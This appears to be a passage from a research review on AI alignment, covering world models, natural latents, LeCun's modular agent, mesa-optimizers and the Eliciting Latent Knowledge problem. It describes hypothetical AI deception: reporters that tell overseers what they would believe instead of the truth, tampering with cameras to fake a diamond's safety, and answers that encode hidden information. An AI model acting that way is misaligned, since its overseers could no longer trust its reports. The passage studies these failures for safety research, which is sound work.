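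Evidence from language models is mixed. Ruthenis cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then answered questions about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but it didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. If the model had a unified world model, the edit should have changed both kinds of answer. Ruthenis suspects that the models of the time were not yet capable enough to need a unified world model, or that researchers had failed to find it. The result also fits the simpler explanation that training stores a fact separately in each place where it helps prediction.

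### Concepts that many models share

The reply's proposal to look for information shared by many models takes a different approach to the same goal. Its example is the concept of a strawberry in Solomonoff induction, which keeps every program that fits the observations. People's concept of a strawberry survived the discovery of quantum field theory, so it can't depend on details that only some theories of matter contain. A designer could therefore extract what a wide range of well-fitting programs have in common and look for the concept there. This narrows the search for human concepts without restricting what any program can express, although, according to the reply, it doesn't solve the whole problem.

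*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a variable in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose two models make the same predictions about observations X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it accounts for everything the observations have in common,

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

and if X₁ alone and X₂ alone are each enough to determine Λ. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of 10,000 flips of the same bent coin. Once we know the coin's probability of heads, one set tells us nothing more about the other. Either set also reveals that probability to within about one percentage point, so the probability is approximately a natural latent. The exact number of heads in the first set is not, because the second set doesn't determine it.

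The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a translation. This supports the reply's idea, but the conditions guarantee only that a translation exists. Someone still has to work out which human word corresponds to which variable.

Relying on shared information can also lead the designer to the wrong concept. In the apple network, the numbers of boxes, bags and apples determine one another, so they carry the same information, and comparing what networks share wouldn't show which number h holds. The problem is worse with cameras. Every program that predicts a camera's images has to compute those images, so the image of a diamond is at least as widely shared as the diamond's location. A designer who relied on sharing alone could easily write a goal about the image instead of the location.

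### Agents with separate parts

Another proposal keeps the agent but gives each of its functions to a separate module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a design by LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist:

| Module | Intended job |
|---|---|
| Perception | estimate the current state of the world from sensors |
| World model | fill in missing information and predict the results of possible actions |
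| Cost | measure present discomfort by a fixed rule and predict future discomfort with a learned "critic" |
| Actor | search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost |
| Short-term memory | store current and predicted states and their costs |
| Configurator | adjust the other modules to the task |

LeCun's main aim was more capable AI, but his design is also attractive for safety. Training can't change the intrinsic cost, the fixed rule that defines the agent's basic drives. In principle, a person could also trace an action to the low-cost outcome the world model predicted for it. Interest in world models has grown since, and a 2026 article from the University of York links much of it to the work of LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Yoshua Bengio.

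The intrinsic cost is fixed, but its input consists of states that the perception module and the world model have learned to represent, and nothing keeps the format of those states constant. The rule could therefore score them wrongly, just as a designer could misread the scrambled counts of apples and pears. The designer could avoid this for a battery level by connecting the rule directly to a sensor, but no sensor measures whether a person nearby is in pain.

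The connections between modules can cause trouble too. Meta AI notes that the gradient of the cost can pass back through the other modules for planning or learning. In planning, this gradient changes the proposed actions, as intended. Suppose it also trains the world model. The battery is really at 0.2, the model predicts p, and training minimizes

(p − 0.2)² + (1 − p)²

where the first term is the prediction error and the second is the discomfort of a low battery. The minimum is at p = 0.6, so training makes the world model overestimate the charge. A designer can prevent this by blocking the cost's gradient before it reaches the world model's parameters, much as gradient routing does with its masks.

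### Could a module contain a rival optimizer?

Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned part that searches for ways to achieve its own goal, which may differ from the designer's. In an online discussion of LeCun's design, the researcher Steven Byrnes was moderately optimistic that this wouldn't happen, because designers can tailor the world model and the value function narrowly to their roles. Another participant added that optimizers emerge because they outperform the alternatives, so training is less likely to create one in a system that already has one. Someone else answered that the pressure to create optimizers comes from the modules' own tasks, since each module may do its task better by optimizing something.

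Byrnes's longer argument, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), accepts much of that answer. A predictor might well search through several ways of processing its data and choose the one that looks best by some internal criterion. If the criterion is poor, the predictions will be poor until training corrects them, but this does no harm. Byrnes thinks the dangerous computations are those that happen because of their effects outside the algorithm. An example is "row-hammering", in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighboring cells in the chip change their values.

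He proposes several ways to avoid encouraging such computations:

- Train on outcomes that already exist. A system that predicts next week's share prices could score better by influencing them, while a system that guesses a hidden word in an old text can't change the word.
- Use gradients from the intended calculation, not trial and error. Trial and error keeps any trick that improves the score, even one that works through the hardware. The standard way of computing gradients assigns no slope to such a trick.
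- Don't act on the predictions without giving the system that information. If people buy a share whenever the system expects a rise, its forecasts of rises come true more often than its forecasts of falls, and it gradually stops forecasting falls.

A commenter objected that training could produce a system with goals in the outside world because that is a simpler solution, even if training never rewards the system's outside effects. Byrnes replied that a predictor doesn't need to plan in the real world, so the ability to do so would make it more complicated. The commenter thought the abilities that prediction does need, such as modeling the world and searching over strategies, might make real-world planning possible without added complexity. Neither could measure which solution was simpler.

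Byrnes is much more hopeful about world models with an explicit graph of variables than about deep networks like the one LeCun proposes, where unintended calculations could more easily go unnoticed. Byrnes also calls a safe world model an "infinitesimal step" toward a safe agent, because the agent's intended optimizer, the actor, could still minimize a badly specified cost.

### What makes a module's output a value?

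Byrnes (2023) examines that danger in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In his paper, LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include drives for empathy but doesn't explain how to write them. Byrnes therefore imagines a method in which people label frames from the agent's cameras for signs of joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict those labels, and the designer freezes the network and puts it in the cost module.

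The actor searches for whatever this network rates highly. It might find that a film with certain artificial textures gets a higher rating than any happy person. Freezing the network prevents training from changing its function, but also from correcting such errors. The critic has a similar weakness, because it has to judge plans unlike anything in the agent's experience. In both cases, the structure remains in the architecture and the agent depends on it, but high ratings no longer track what the designer cared about.

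Instead of using a separate rating network, a designer could try to find a "value" variable inside the world model. An online exchange about human values shows the difficulty. One researcher proposed that the mind estimates value as a hidden variable in a model of its rewards. Another asked what would mark that variable, rather than another, as "value", and what would happen if the world model had no suitable variable. The first researcher's best guess was that this part of the mind has a lot of built-in structure, though the details were unknown.

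In LeCun's proposal, the designer connects a separate cost module to the actor, so it is clear which output controls decisions. Whether "value" accurately describes that output still depends on what the module computes for states that nobody has checked.

### Training a reporter to reveal what a model knows

If people can't read a world model, they could train a system to answer questions about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, call the problem of training such a system ELK. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor takes a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate these predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions with the best predicted result.

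Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the tampering, including the fact that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal values to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter only on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

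Two different reporters fit this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator searches those positions for the diamond. The human simulator instead computes what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
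|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, simple actions | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a perfect false picture | No | Yes |

Training includes only the kinds of situation in the first two rows, so both reporters have the same loss. If people mislabel 1 percent of the examples, the human simulator has a lower loss than the translator, because it reproduces their mistakes and the translator doesn't.

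Better labels can rule out some unintended reporters, but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fail on these examples. But a reporter that simulates the best reasoning possible with human knowledge could answer correctly on all of them and still miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to people.

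Christiano and colleagues judge each method by its worst case. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which that method would produce the wrong reporter. Such a counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not that it usually would. To keep the analysis manageable, they mostly assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others.

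### Two penalties and how they fail

When both reporters fit the data equally well, a regularizer, an extra training term that favors some solutions, could determine which one training produces. An obvious choice is to penalize complexity. This could favor the translator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the human simulator has to contain a complete model of human reasoning.

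The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The human simulator stays roughly the same size, but the translator's dictionary grows. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits, and the dictionary takes 300,000 for every level of description between the predictor's physics and everyday objects. The translator is simpler with three levels, but a fourth brings it to 1.2 million bits, and the penalty then favors the simulator. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

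Another regularizer penalizes a reporter for using values that appear late in the predictor's computation. The predictor normally computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The translator can therefore use earlier values than the human simulator, which needs the finished video. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, so the reporter can't avoid it by reading only the earliest values and calculating everything else itself.

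The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody could detect it. After the tampering, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds evidence either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors a reporter that misses the thefts it was supposed to reveal.

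In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, held a contest for better ideas. The center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. The center gave prizes to ideas that overcame all the counterexamples it had already published, then found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI system reconstruct the predictor's internal values. Truthful answers should help more than false ones because they include information about hidden events. But a reporter could give false answers and encode the same information in its choice of words. Even if its wording were fixed, it could encode the information in arbitrary answers about things people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon. The same kind of leakage occurs in concept bottleneck models.

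### ELK in 2025 and 2026

In the original report, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page about the research group's own project on the problem, the most common approach in practice is some version of asking the model what it thinks.

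The work on natural latents shows that a translation between the predictor's concepts and people's must exist if the diamond's location meets the paper's conditions and the predictor and people agree about the observations. But the existence of a translation doesn't make training favor the translator over the human simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) still describes the problem in terms of these two reporters. It cites hopeful evidence that language models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. For example, models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found, without using labels, directions in models' internal activations that help separate true statements from false ones. However, a model may not use this information when it answers.

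The paper's method varies the quality of oversight during training and makes the model's output depend on that quality. At deployment, the developer asks for the output that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, hoping the model will extend the pattern beyond the evaluators used in training and draw on knowledge that none of them had. But training can't include an ideal evaluator, and at least two patterns fit the evaluators it does include. The model could learn to report more of what it represents as the evaluator improves, or to simulate what a better-informed person would believe. Which one it learns depends on its inductive bias.
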